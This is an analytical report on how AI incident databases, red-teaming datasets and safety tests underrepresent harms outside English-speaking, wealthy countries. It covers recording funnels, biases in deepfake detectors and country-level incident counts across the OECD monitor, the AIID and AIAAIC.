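# Language and geography gaps in the evidence on AI harms

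## What counts as a reported AI harm and who keeps the records

Public knowledge about harm from artificial intelligence (AI) comes mainly from databases of reported incidents, datasets of deliberate attempts to make AI systems misbehave, and standardised safety tests. Governments, companies and researchers use these sources when deciding which dangers to deal with first. All three lean heavily on English and on a few rich countries, so they may miss harms that happen elsewhere or in other languages.

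In May 2020, South Africa's social security agency launched the Social Relief of Distress grant, a temporary payment, and used an automated system to vet applicants. The High Court later found the vetting system unconstitutional and invalid, as the legal scholar Mark Gaffley explains in Wits University's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026). The government has appealed. Anyone can now find out about the system because a think tank and a civil society movement brought the case. A single refusal is much harder to find. Suppose the system wrongly rejects a woman in a rural district who speaks little English. She does not know that software made the decision, she does not appeal, and she borrows money to eat. No journalist writes about her, and no database records what happened.

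How many harms like hers are missing from the public evidence, and in which languages and countries? Does their absence push safety work towards the wrong problems? An empty record is hard to interpret because it can mean that AI did little harm in a place, that few people there used AI or were judged by it, or that harm happened and nobody recorded it.

### Incidents and hazards

In May 2024, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body with 38 member states, published definitions of "AI incident" and "AI hazard" that it wants regulators everywhere to share. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an AI incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm can be an injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure,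 a violation of human rights or of laws protecting basic rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm. The monitor searches international news for both, using language models to sort the articles.

The AI Incident Database (AIID), which the Responsible AI Collaborative now runs, opened to the public in November 2020 and relies more on human editors. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) sets out the current rules. The editors accept any alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system played an important part, and they do not rule on whether the allegation is true. A near harm must involve a real chain of events that something outside the system interrupted. For example, an event qualifies if a worker cuts the power to a robot that is behaving dangerously, but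 usually not if the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down. The editors record potential harms separately as "issues", which roughly match the OECD's hazards.

AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) is the oldest of these collections. It began in June 2019 as a private project on the reputational risks of AI, according to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, and later became an open public resource. Its scope includes algorithms and automation generally, so the South African vetting system would fit whether or not it counts as AI. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) quotes AIAAIC's 2025 definition of an incident, which covers sudden crises, losses and breakdowns that did or could have done harm, provided that the event "becomes public". Under this definition, a harm that never becomes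 public does not count as an incident.

One disputed case shows how the wording of a definition affects which reports count as incidents. By 2022 the AIID had received at least nine reports about facial recognition that Israeli security forces used at Palestinian checkpoints. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022), in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, explain that the editors had not yet accepted these as incidents and were waiting for a known misidentification of a Palestinian. The editors could instead have treated the system's existence as an infringement of privacy and of the right not to suffer discrimination. But the database counts only harm that would not have occurred without the AI, and human guards might impose similar harms without the cameras. McGregor and colleagues proposed the "issue" category partly to keep a record of reports like these.

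Under the OECD's definition, the surveillance is already an incident if it violates human rights, even if nobody is misidentified. Otherwise, it is at least arguably a hazard. AIAAIC's definition is a poor fit, because a standing system of surveillance is not a sudden event. But AIAAIC also has entry types for systems and issues, as *Not My Voice!* (2024) describes, and the checkpoints could go there. (These are readings of the OECD's and AIAAIC's definitions, not decisions that either body is known to have made.) The same checkpoints could therefore count as one incident under the OECD's definition and none under the AIID's. Whether the AIID's condition is met also depends on place, because somebody at a checkpoint has to notice a misidentification, document it and get it published before the editors can act.

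Some definitions also include cases that others would exclude. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, found that AIAAIC listed a case in which scientific journals had published papers with AI-generated introductions. They thought this case did not meet an earlier OECD definition. The definitions still share enough for most comparisons. An AI incident has caused harm or, in some databases, nearly did, while an AI hazard could plausibly lead to harm but has not yet done so.

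### What each body of evidence can show

**Incident databases** are the only main source that starts from events in the world. A well-documented entry establishes who suffered what, through which system, and sometimes what the operator did about it. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) also treats the recorded harm as a hard lower bound, since the true total cannot be smaller than what is on record. That bound is a little less certain where entries rest on unproven allegations.

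A count of entries cannot give a rate of harm. Mengesha and colleagues point out that it mixes the tendency of people to report, the scale on which people use AI systems, and the frequency of harm for a given amount of use. In the simplest form:

recorded incidents = exposure × harm rate × recording probability

Exposure is the opportunity for harm, for example the number of people who use a system or are judged by it. The recording probability is the chance that a harm, once it has occurred, ends up in the database. In one invented country, ten million people use a chatbot, one in 100,000 comes to harm, and a fifth of the cases reach the database, so there are 100 harms and 20 entries. In a second, two million people use it, five in 100,000 come to harm, and one case in fifty reaches the database, so there are again 100 harms but only two entries. Users in the second country face five times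 the risk, but their country would look ten times safer to someone comparing the number of entries.

Some harms are also hard to record as incidents wherever they happen. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 child-related incidents from the OECD, AIID and AIAAIC collections, warns that the method favours acute, legally visible and alarming events. A child's slowly growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produces a single reportable event. Every case in the study came through a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform, and none contained a child's own account. Harm that shows up only in statistics is also hard to record under the AIID's rules. If a source reports a disparity between groups without identifiable events, Atherton and McGregor tell editors to file it as an issue rather than an incident until someone can trace the underlying cases.

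Legal reporting duties do little to fill these gaps. Mengesha and colleagues found that, as of May 2026, only the European Union, California and New York had laws with AI-specific reporting mandates. New York's takes effect in 2027. None of these laws requires the authorities to publish the reports.

**Red-teaming datasets** record attempts by people, or sometimes programs, to find an AI system's weaknesses by making it behave harmfully. A typical item is a request for something dangerous or abusive, often with the system's answer and a label for the type of harm. The contents depend on what the red teamers thought of trying. Such a dataset can prove that a system is capable of a harmful answer, but not that anyone outside the exercise asked for the same thing or suffered from the answer. Developers can also use it to train the next system to refuse such requests.

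Hausa speakers may have written the items in a Hausa dataset, or someone may have translated them from English. Hausa is one of the main languages of northern Nigeria. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) calls items "native" only if people wrote or collected them in the language itself. Translation can carry over a direct statement about suicide, but it will not supply the euphemisms that Hausa speakers use for it, because those were never in the English original.

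**Safety tests** give a system a fixed set of inputs and score its results against expected answers. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) uses HateCheck as an illustration. This test suite for hate-speech detectors pairs sentences that share a word but differ in intent. In one pair, the first sentence uses "queer" as an insult and the second reads "We fought hard for queer rights." A filter that reacts only to the word gets one of them wrong. Unlike incident databases, tests have a known denominator, because the tester knows how many sentences went in as well as how many the system got wrong. But because the tester chose the sentences, a 5% failure rate on them does not mean that the system gets 5% of real posts wrong, let alone that 5% of users come to harm.

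Sidhu and colleagues also note that tests cover only the failures somebody anticipated, under controlled conditions that may not resemble real use. According to *Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide* (2026), people in the Global South often mix languages, such as Hindi or Arabic with English, while the safety filters on the models they use were often designed in English and checked on benchmarks for well-supported languages. A good score on such a benchmark is weak evidence that the filters work when a user changes language mid-sentence.

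Failures found in testing rarely appear in incident records. The AI Incident Database (AIID) normally excludes benchmark failures that had no consequence outside the test. If a model fails every safety prompt in some language and no reporter covers the people who use it in that language, the test can accurately show a serious hazard while the database accurately shows no reported incidents.

### Language is one gap, geography another

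Discussions of missing evidence often conflate language and country because the two so often coincide. An invented example helps separate them. A lender's chatbot wrongly tells a customer that a loan has no late fee, and she loses her savings. Credit is a realistic setting for this example. *Nigeria Is Building an AI Economy* (Madueke, 2026) describes a country that is introducing AI in credit and public services faster than it can govern the technology.

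| Where it happens | The conversation is in English | The conversation is in another language |
|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | Geography gap. Editors abroad could read the story, but a Nigerian newspaper, court or regulator has to bring it out, and the editors have to look there. | Hausa: both gaps. Local institutions have to pick up the case, and someone has to find and understand the account in Hausa. |
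| United States | Neither gap, though the customer may still tell nobody. | Spanish: language gap. The databases already follow American news and courts, but her complaint, and perhaps the only report of it, is in Spanish. |

The two cases need different remedies. Searching American news in Spanish would help with the Spanish case but not with the English one in Nigeria, which needs better local sources. Similarly, an English-language test nominally covers the Nigerian customer's language but may include nothing about Nigerian lenders or how Nigerians use English.

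The Hausa and Spanish cases differ both in country and in how much digital text the language has, with Spanish having far more. Comparing English with Hausa inside Nigeria is a better way to isolate the effect of language.

Some of the gravest documented cases involve both language and geography gaps. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* cites a human-rights assessment, commissioned by Facebook, which concluded that before 2018 the company had not done enough to stop people using its platform to incite violence in Myanmar. It also cites Amnesty International's finding that during the war in northern Ethiopia, Meta's algorithms amplified content targeting Tigrayans and its moderation systems failed to respond properly to it. In both countries, the systems provided the least support for the languages of the most exposed communities. Neither case alone is enough to separate the effect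 of language from the effect of place.

### "Low-resource languages" and the "Global South"

A low-resource language is one with little digital text or labelled data, however many people speak it. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* ranks Hausa as low-resource, Swahili as medium-resource and French as high-resource. In August 2026, Daniel Mahler reported in the World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* that English accounts for nearly half of the world's web addresses, while some languages of low- and middle-income countries are underrepresented despite having hundreds of millions of speakers. Web addresses are a rough measure of how much each language is used because they leave out speech and private messages, but public web text is a large part of what AI models learn from.

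The term describes the supply of data as a single scale, but a language can have plenty of news text and hardly any labelled examples of abuse. The same audit of training datasets found that coverage in safety material also depends on what local researchers and civic groups have chosen to work on, so a language with fewer resources overall can have better coverage of a particular harm.

"Global South" is even less precise. It usually means the lower- and middle-income countries of Africa, Latin America, Asia and the Pacific, but lists differ on whether to include some countries, such as China. It groups countries that have large national newsrooms and active courts with countries that have neither. It is also a poor guide to language, since English, French, Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic are all widely spoken there. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) notes that some countries of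 the Global North also have languages that AI development serves poorly. It mentions a monitor, backed by the German government, that aims to track how well leading models perform in up to 200 languages.

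## How a harm becomes a record, and where it gets lost

Mengesha and colleagues describe a funnel with six filters between a harm and an incident database, and the harm can be lost at any of them. Someone must be able to detect the harm, and someone must attribute it to an AI system. A record of it, such as a complaint, a screenshot or a court file, must be created and survive. That record must reach a person who reports it. The people or software behind a database must find the report, and the report must fit the database's definition of an incident.

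Their example of a harm that is unlikely to be recorded is a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises residents of certain postcodes. Each applicant sees only her own refusal, so she cannot see the pattern. Nobody affected can afford to sue, and no journalist reports on it. The lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having identified the pattern. Even the most careful editor could not have added this case, because nobody had written about it.

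A shocking answer from a chatbot in the United States has a far better chance of being recorded. It goes viral, the company issues a statement, and the case passes most of the filters within days. Mengesha and colleagues place some harms between these extremes, such as algorithmic bias revealed by a lawsuit or an academic survey. Besides geography and language, their explanation includes how visible the harm is, whether the operator has reasons to keep quiet, and whether the victims have a public voice.

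### What the filters do to a count

The funnel breaks the recording probability into separate steps:

recorded harms = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × product of the pass rates

Each pass rate is the share of harms that get through one filter, out of those that got through all the earlier ones. Multiplying the rates therefore gives the exact probability that a harm is recorded, even if the filters influence each other.

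Mengesha and colleagues give no rates for the six filters, so the rates in this example are invented. The example also merges the six into four. In country A, 1,000 people suffer a harm. Half of them notice it, and 40% of those connect it with AI. Half of the remaining cases reach a news report or another public document, and database editors find and accept 80% of those.

Country A: 1,000 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 80 recorded harms

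Country B also has 1,000 harms, but its first three pass rates are half as high.

Country B: 1,000 × 0.25 × 0.2 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 10 recorded harms

Three successive halvings produce an eightfold gap. In this example the editors treat the two countries identically, so an audit of their decisions would find no bias. Country A's record is also poor, since it misses 920 of the 1,000 harms.

Someone who saw only the 80 entries and the 10 entries could explain them in other ways:

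| | People exposed | Harms per 1,000 people exposed | Harms | Recording probability | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 1,000,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 8% | 80 |
| Country B, if fewer harms get through the filters | 1,000,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1% | 10 |
| Country B, if fewer people use AI or are subject to it | 125,000 | 1 | 125 | 8% | 10 |
| Country B, if AI does less harm per person there | 1,000,000 | 0.125 | 125 | 8% | 10 |

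The counts fit all three versions of country B equally well, and a real country could be a mixture of them. Telling them apart requires information from outside the database, such as the number of users. This is why Mengesha and colleagues estimate exposure and harm separately before drawing any conclusion about risk.

In the formula, doubling the pass rate at one filter doubles the number of entries only if the extra cases pass the later filters as often as the old ones did. But if a campaign teaches people to notice subtle harms, many of the extra cases may be too subtle for any newspaper to cover.

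### Noticing the harm and identifying AI as the cause

When software is used to detect harm, its sensitivity can depend on language. *Disability Across Cultures* (2025) tested language models on ableist speech, which demeans disabled people. It extended an existing English dataset into a small Hindi one with both formal and casual speech. The models consistently rated the Hindi speech as much less ableist than the English. A platform that relied on such models would flag less of the abuse aimed at disabled Hindi speakers, so its statistics would understate how much abuse they receive.

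People can also notice a harm without knowing that AI was involved, like the applicant for a South African grant who sees a refusal but not the software behind it. The best measurements of this attribution filter concern deepfakes, which are images, video or audio generated or altered with AI to pass as real. A fake recording of a politician can do damage immediately but is hard to log as an AI incident until someone shows that AI produced it.

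In WIRED's *AI-Fakes Detection Is Failing Voters in the Global South* (2024), Sam Gregory of WITNESS, a nonprofit that helps people use technology to defend human rights, said that most detection tools offer 85% to 90% confidence at best. He said that confidence falls sharply with material from places like Bangladesh or Senegal, where the people on screen are not white or are not speaking English. He blamed training data that favoured American-accented English and faces common in the West. Richard Ngamita, founder of Thraets, a group that studies digital threats in Africa, also pointed to cheap phones, which produce low-quality video. Developers trained many of the early detectors on high-quality media.

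Slow answers can do as much damage as wrong ones. Ngamita's Ghana-based team had to send suspicious material to a European university for checking. Sabhanaz Rashid Diya of the Tech Global Institute, a think tank, told WIRED that a confident answer takes at least a few weeks. By then, an election may be over, and a newspaper may no longer want the story.

The article became incident 801 in the AI Incident Database (AIID). The entry, *Bias in AI Deepfake Detection Undermines Election Security in Global South*, is based on this article alone and gives the date as 2 September 2024. It lists citizens, journalists and fact-checkers across the Global South among those harmed. The database therefore counts failures on several continents as a single incident, and includes them because an American magazine wrote about them in English.

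These accounts come from interviews, and laboratory tests support them only in part. In *Bridging the SEA Gap*, Phukan, Girish and colleagues (2026) tested a detector of fake speech that they had trained on English and Chinese. Its accuracy was 94% on those two languages and 71% on recordings in Tamil, Hindi, Thai, Indonesian, Malay and Vietnamese. Its equal error rate, which is the share of real recordings it wrongly flags when set to miss the same share of fake ones, rose from about 7% to 28%.

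When Phukan and colleagues added recordings in the six languages to the training data, the same type of detector reached 87% on those languages. Much of the loss therefore came from missing training data, which could be supplied. Language may not explain the whole drop, because the recordings in the six languages came from different speech collections and probably also differed in sound quality.

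Segna, Tschesche and Rohrbach (2026) made a more controlled comparison in *BabelFake* and found a weaker effect. They recorded 496 people speaking English, German, Italian, French or Spanish on their own devices, then applied the same faking methods to all five languages. No language was consistently harder for the detectors. They scored each detector by its AUC, the chance that it rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random real clip. Guessing would score 50%. The best detector scored 81% on English, 84% on Spanish and about 78% on Italian.

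That detector scored 81% on white participants and 75% on everyone else, but most of the gaps Segna and colleagues found between groups were under four points. The method of faking mattered far more. With one technique for altering lip movements, the same detector scored 67% when the voice was also fake and 44%, worse than guessing, when the voice was real.

All five of these languages are European and have plenty of data, so detectors could still do much worse in Thai or Tamil. But the result is evidence against the claim that detectors work only in English.

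An experiment in *FairTalking-Bench* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect of training data most clearly. The researchers trained the same types of detector on two equally large sets of videos, one balanced by race, gender and age and the other skewed, then tested both versions on the same balanced videos. With each detector set to flag only one real video in 1,000, one detector caught 68% of the fakes after skewed training and 90% after balanced training. Existing detectors did badly on these videos whoever was in them. Of the 17 that Wu and colleagues tested without retraining, 15 had an AUC below 72%.

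Results from the field are also mixed. Since March 2023, WITNESS has run a service that connects journalists, fact-checkers and human rights groups with forensic experts. In 36% of the cases it analysed, some of the most advanced tools gave no reliable result, for reasons including heavy compression and unrepresentative training data. People presumably send in the clips they cannot resolve themselves, so the rate for ordinary clips could be much lower.

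Detection tools can also wrongly attribute a person's work to AI. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of research, discusses text detectors that use low perplexity as a sign of AI writing. Perplexity measures how hard a text is for a language model to predict. These detectors wrongly flag English-test essays by non-native speakers more often than essays by native speakers, possibly because the non-native essays use less varied language. The survey adds that text in minority languages tends to have higher perplexity than English text. If so, the same detectors would tend to misclassify AI-written text in those languages as human writing.

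The formula assumes that every entry is a real harm from AI, but some are false alarms. Diya worried that inflated figures could lead legislators to crack down on imaginary problems. A false alarm can also be a harm itself, as when a cheating detector leads a teacher to accuse an innocent student.

### Courts and newsrooms

After someone recognises an AI harm, it still has to become public. Courts can make that happen, as in the South African grant case. Mengesha and colleagues say the credit-scoring case disappears partly because of a lack of money to pursue a claim. They do not measure how access to courts or press freedom affects the chance that an AI harm becomes public. Fewer cases probably become public where lawsuits are expensive or reporters risk arrest, but so far only reasoning and individual examples support this.

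The evidence on newsrooms is much better, although it comes from research on natural disasters, not AI. *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (Eisensee and Strömberg, 2007) examined which of about 5,000 disasters outside the United States between 1968 and 2002 appeared on the evening news of the main American television networks. About 10% did. The share was over 15% for Europe and for South and Central America, but under 5% for Africa and the Pacific.

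They also compared disasters of the same type and size. They estimated that an African disaster had to kill 45 times as many people as a European one to have the same chance of coverage. In their model, each doubling of the death toll adds the same small amount to the chance of coverage, so it takes many doublings to make up even a moderate gap between continents. The figure therefore doesn't mean that African disasters got one forty-fifth of the attention. The raw shares are more useful for the funnel, and they suggest a pass rate at least three times as high for Europe as for Africa, though part of that gap reflects the types of disaster each continent has.

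The networks covered around 30% of earthquakes and volcanic eruptions but under 5% of epidemics, droughts and food shortages. Africa has many droughts and food shortages, so its disasters were less likely to be covered even apart from their location. Harm from the credit-scoring model is at a similar disadvantage, because it happens slowly and there is nothing to film.

Coverage also depends on luck. Eisensee and Strömberg describe two storms in India about a year apart. The networks covered the first, which killed 250 people. They did not mention the second, which killed 278 but struck on the day of a school shooting near Atlanta.

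American television before 2002 is a narrow sample. Fetzer and Garg (2025), in *Social and Genetic Ties Drive Skewed Cross-Border Media Coverage of Disasters*, used 135 million articles from 466 news sources in 123 countries to measure how much coverage of a country rose after a disaster there. They then used their model to predict coverage of hypothetical storms. In German media, a storm that killed 100 people in Bangladesh would get about as much extra coverage as one that killed 43 in Italy or 62 in Mexico. In Indian media, a storm that killed 45 people in Bangladesh would get about as much extra coverage as one that killed 100 in Italy or Mexico. These figures are rough, since the model explains only about 19% of the variation in coverage.

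If AI harms follow the same pattern, which countries appear to have few of them depends partly on where a database's newspapers are published. A database that relied on Indian media might have a fuller record for Bangladesh than for Italy.

A common language may not help much either. University of Bonn's *Droughts and Floods Attract Little Media Attention* (2026) summarises the published version of the study, which covers more than 2,600 disasters. Personal ties between two countries, measured partly by Facebook friendships, predicted coverage, but geographical closeness and similarity of language did not. On that evidence, an AI harm in Nigeria would not necessarily attract attention in Britain just because the victim and the local reporters used English.

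Both teams could study what the media left out because they had a separate list of disasters, based on official figures where possible. No such list exists for AI harms, so nobody can yet calculate what share of them the media report.

### Finding the report and accepting it

After a report is published, someone still has to find it and add it to a database. For the AIID, this depends largely on a small group of volunteers. When Mengesha and colleagues wrote, the AIID had received 5,866 submissions, and 4,932 (84%) came from 123 named contributors. Most contributors said they read an article describing an incident and then submitted it. Some also set up keyword alerts or used language models and Google Translate to cover sources in other languages. A report in a Hausa newspaper therefore gets into the database if one of these people reads Hausa or happens to search for it.

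The OECD's monitor does not depend on volunteers, because it receives groups of related articles automatically from a news intelligence platform. But it can count one harm several times. The software processes news in a rolling four-day window, so articles about the same event that appear further apart may become separate entries. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor's entries for 2025 for US cases involving chatbots and self-harm, and found 77 matches. After they removed duplicates and general stories that combined many cases, three individual cases remained.

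Repeat entries probably widen the gap between countries, because a harm that journalists cover for months can produce several entries while one they ignore produces none. In the formula, the final pass rate for well-covered harms can therefore be greater than one.

Harms can be lost at the last stage because of how databases define an incident. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) analysed 499 incidents from the AIID and AIAAIC and warned that both databases define an incident as a single event, which tends to exclude harms that build up over time. Even if a journalist had exposed the credit-scoring model, editors might have struggled to find one event to record, and the AIID would probably have filed it as an issue rather than an incident.

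When a language model judges whether a report describes harm, as in the OECD's monitor, the report's language might affect the result. The models in *Disability Across Cultures* underrated harm in Hindi. Those models were rating abusive speech, though, while news reports usually state outright that someone was hurt, which may be much easier for the OECD's models to recognise in any language.

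## What the incident databases show by country and language

Africa has more than 1.5 billion people, nearly a fifth of humanity. Between February 2020 and July 2026, African countries accounted for about 1.3% of the entries in the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) and about 4.2% of those in the AI Incident Database (AIID). Both percentages come from *Strengthening AI Incident Monitoring and Reporting in Africa for Global AI Safety* (Iradukunda, 2026), a post on the AIID's blog.

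Both shares are far below Africa's share of the world's population. One is three times the other, although they describe the same continent over the same years, so the percentages must partly reflect how each database collects its cases.

### How each database finds and locates its cases

AIM is the most automated of the three main databases. It draws on Event Registry, a news platform that groups articles about the same happening into "events" and tags them with concepts such as facial recognition or self-driving cars. Since November 2024, language models have filtered and classified these events, according to the OECD. A small model discards events that appear irrelevant, and a larger one labels the others as incidents, hazards or neither. The models then label the individual articles, and if most of an event's articles receive a different label from the event itself, the event takes that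 label.

Another model uses three articles from different outlets to write the summary and identify the country. At this stage, the OECD ranks outlets within their own countries, partly for "fair geographical representation". This ranking affects how AIM describes events it has already accepted, but cannot add events that Event Registry missed.

Before November 2024, AIM used a narrower method. OECD's note *Event Registry data* describes software that looked for sentences connecting two named things, such as Tesla and its Autopilot, with an AI failure. Its developers trained it on 766 sentences about incidents and 996 similar sentences that were not. In testing, 89% of the sentences it flagged were about incidents, and it caught 90% of those that were. These scores apply only to the kind of text it was given, and the note describes the feed as more than 150,000 English articles a day. A method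 that depends on names probably also favours famous products over, say, a welfare office's unnamed software.

The OECD does not list the languages AIM now scans. Its current description of AIM repeats the figure of 150,000 articles but leaves out the word "English". Some recent entries look like local news, including a WhatsApp scam in the Turkish province of Kocaeli and a Bulgarian ombudsman's warning about automated reviews of disability decisions. Either story could have come from a local-language newspaper or from an English-language news service in the same country. *The Hidden Impact of Global Tech Economy*, a student account of a talk by Marko Grobelnik, one of AIM's developers, says the system may miss harms not reported in English. The account is second-hand and may describe the older method.

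The country labels can also be wrong. Grobelnik, Massri and colleagues (2024), in *Pojavljanje incidentov ob uporabi Umetne Inteligence*, searched AIM for their own country, Slovenia, in August 2024 and found two entries out of 12,883. One was about Microsoft's rising carbon emissions and came up only because an article said the company used more electricity than Slovenia. This mistake, made under the old method, accounted for half of Slovenia's entries, but a similar one would hardly affect the count for the United States.

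Anyone can submit a report to the AIID through a web form, and human editors review the submissions, but a few people have supplied most of its cases. Agarwal and Nene found that by May 2024 Daniel Atherton, one of the editors, had submitted 149 of the 657 incidents (23%) and Khoa Lam 93 (14%). Another 15% were submitted anonymously. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) found that the database held 962 incidents and 4,743 reports in March 2025. Most submitters had sent a single report, and the most prolific were current or former editors.

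It is harder to say where the AIID's incidents happened. *Why We Need to Know More* (2022), a comparison of incident databases, lists a location field for the AIID, but Agarwal and Nene found no country field in its data two years later. The location field probably belonged to one of the optional classification schemes that researchers have applied to some incidents. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues report in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) that the larger of the two main schemes covered 214 of more than 750 incidents. Iradukunda does not explain how she assigned the AIID's incidents to countries. She also writes that the African shares "averaged" 1.3% and 4.2%, which could mean an average of monthly shares rather than a share of all entries.

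AIAAIC also accepts submissions from anyone and reviews them before publication. It does not publish its contributors' details, so outsiders cannot check whether a few people dominate its submissions too. It does have a country field, which Agarwal and Nene describe as covering an incident's geographic origin, its primary extent, or both. A case can therefore count as American because an American company built the system, even if most of the people it harmed live elsewhere.

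All three databases rely mainly on English-language news, legal and regulatory reporting, according to *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*. Adding other languages does not necessarily make coverage even. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) built a newer dataset, described in *RiskNet*, starting from 674 million articles in a general web archive of news. They added 8.8 million Chinese-language articles, nearly three million negative stories about AI from a commercial Chinese news collection, and trending topics from Chinese platforms such as Weibo and Douyin. These additions should make harms in China easier to find, but would do little to reveal harms to Hausa or Swahili speakers.

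### The count by country

The most detailed published breakdown is now two and a half years old. Agarwal and Nene counted the most common country labels among the 905 incidents in AIAAIC on 5 May 2024. The last column of this table shows their counts divided by rough 2024 populations.

| Country | Incidents in AIAAIC | Share of 905 | Incidents per 100 million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 424 | 46.9% | about 125 |
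| United Kingdom | 59 | 6.5% | about 85 |
| China | 53 | 5.9% | about 4 |
| India | 21 | 2.3% | about 1.4 |
| Canada | 18 | 2.0% | about 45 |

Another 26 incidents had the label "USA; Global" and 21 had only "Global". Per person, the United States had more than 80 times as many entries as India. Some of that difference must come from the labelling, since many of the companies that build AI are American.

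Inferring geography from company names has the same problem. Agarwal and Nene point out that Tesla, Facebook, Google, Amazon and OpenAI were among the most frequent deployers in the AIID, and conclude that its incidents mostly involve American systems. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares 1,901 incidents with what companies disclose to investors, also warns that incident databases overrepresent large, English-speaking AI actors. But a list of American companies doesn't show where the victims were. If ChatGPT gives dangerous advice to someone in Lagos, the company on record is still OpenAI.

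The news sources are more direct evidence of where the AIID's contributors were looking. In May 2024, the eight most common, all British or American, were the Guardian (143 reports), the Verge, the New York Times, the Washington Post, WIRED, Vice, Reuters and the BBC. Together they supplied 632 reports, roughly a fifth of the more than 3,000 that Paeth and colleagues counted in the database later that year. The AIID thus depended much less on a few outlets than on a few submitters. The published figures do not show what share of the remaining reports came from outside Britain and America.

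More recent evidence is patchier. The 20 newest entries on the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* (AIM) on 10 November 2026 included three each from the United States, South Korea and Australia, and two from the United Kingdom. India, China, Serbia, Türkiye, Bulgaria, Germany, Norway and Spain had one each, and one entry about the European Union's border system had no country. None was from Africa or Latin America, but this is weak evidence of a gap in coverage. If 1.3% of AIM's entries are African, a random set of 20 would contain none about 77% of the time. AIM also sometimes includes local Latin American stories. In October 2026, it listed the arrest of a man accused of using AI to cheat in the Brazilian bar exam in São Luís.

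The AIID publishes the titles of its new incidents, which allow a rough hand count by country. It added 148 incidents between May and July 2026. Among the 122 numbered 1471 to 1592, at least 37 titles (30%) name a place or public institution in the United States. Fifteen are about Kosovo and seven about India. Brazil, Indonesia, South Africa, Egypt and Ghana have one each. These counts are minimums because many titles do not indicate a place. They also cover only part of one batch, so they cannot show whether the American share has fallen since 2024.

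The number of Indian incidents in a database may depend on how Indian newspapers write about AI, as well as how often. *The Many Morals of AI* (2026) analysed 8,924 articles about AI from 12 English-language outlets in North America, India, China and the Middle East. The odds that an article framed AI as a moral warning were about half as high in the Indian papers as in the North American ones. After adjustment for how positive or negative the articles were in general, the odds were still about a fifth lower. All the articles were in English, so this difference would remain even if a database could process Indian news without difficulty. Software that looks for reports of harm may find less in an article that presents an AI system as progress than in one that presents the same system as a moral warning.

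A search limited to one country can also find far more incidents. *Key Findings*, part of one individual's online project, describes 282 AI-related incidents in India between 2021 and 2026. Its criteria are broad enough to include human-made rumours that recommendation algorithms helped to spread, so its total is not comparable with AIAAIC's 21. At most, it suggests that a determined searcher can find plenty of Indian material.

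### Why the AIID has a larger African share than AIM

Iradukunda writes that the AIID scans regional sources, including African news and fact-checking services, but does not report how many African incidents this found. The editors' work in south-eastern Europe shows that a deliberate search can strongly affect a count.

Between February and April 2026, Atherton ran concentrated searches of Balkan news and fact-checking sites for cases the database had missed (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*). He found fake medical advertisements from Croatia and Bulgaria dating from 2024. In the following months, reports of manipulated videos around Kosovo's election led him to work backwards through local coverage. The 15 Kosovo incidents in the hand count come largely from that work. They make up 12% of the 122 titles, although Kosovo has fewer than two million people. Atherton warns that such clusters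 do not measure how often harm occurs in a country.

Local journalists had already published these stories, so the cases had passed the earlier stages of the funnel, in which somebody notices the harm, attributes it to AI and makes it public. They were missing from the database only because nobody there had found them.

It is numerically plausible that similar searches explain the AIID's higher African share. The database had assigned 1,618 incident numbers by the end of July 2026. If 4.2% of those incidents were African, there would be about 68, and removing 48 of them would lower the share to AIM's 1.3%. Three searches as productive as the one in Kosovo would find almost that many.

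AIM's method may explain some of the difference. Iradukunda's figures cover 78 months, and for the first 57 of them AIM used its older, English-language method. That method could draw on newspapers in Nigeria, Kenya or Ghana, but would have missed a harm reported only in French in Senegal or in Arabic in Egypt. The OECD is re-annotating its older entries with the new method, which can correct their classification but will not add events that AIM missed.

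AIM also includes hazards, which made up seven of the 20 entries from November 2026. These included a Bank of England warning about financial risks, a forecast of job losses in Germany, and Norway's limits on new data centres. Central banks and governments in rich countries probably generate more international news of this kind. If so, hazard entries lower Africa's share of AIM even if the amount of harm there is unchanged. Repeated entries for heavily covered stories have a similar effect. They should be less common in the AIID, where Atherton and McGregor tell editors to treat a later article about the same event as an additional report, not a new incident.

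The difference between the databases also affects research that pools them, because the geography of the combined collection is mostly AIM's. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) pooled 7,027 entries from AIM, 1,478 from AIAAIC and 1,200 from the AIID. AIM supplied nearly six times as many entries as the AIID, but if Iradukunda's percentages applied to that sample, it would have supplied fewer than twice as many African ones (about 91 against 50).

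### Population or AI use as the yardstick

Africa has about 18% of the world's people. Its share of incidents in AIM is about one-fourteenth of its population share, and its share in the AIID is about a quarter. Exposure to AI systems is a better basis for comparison than population, because people who have no contact with these systems cannot be harmed by them.

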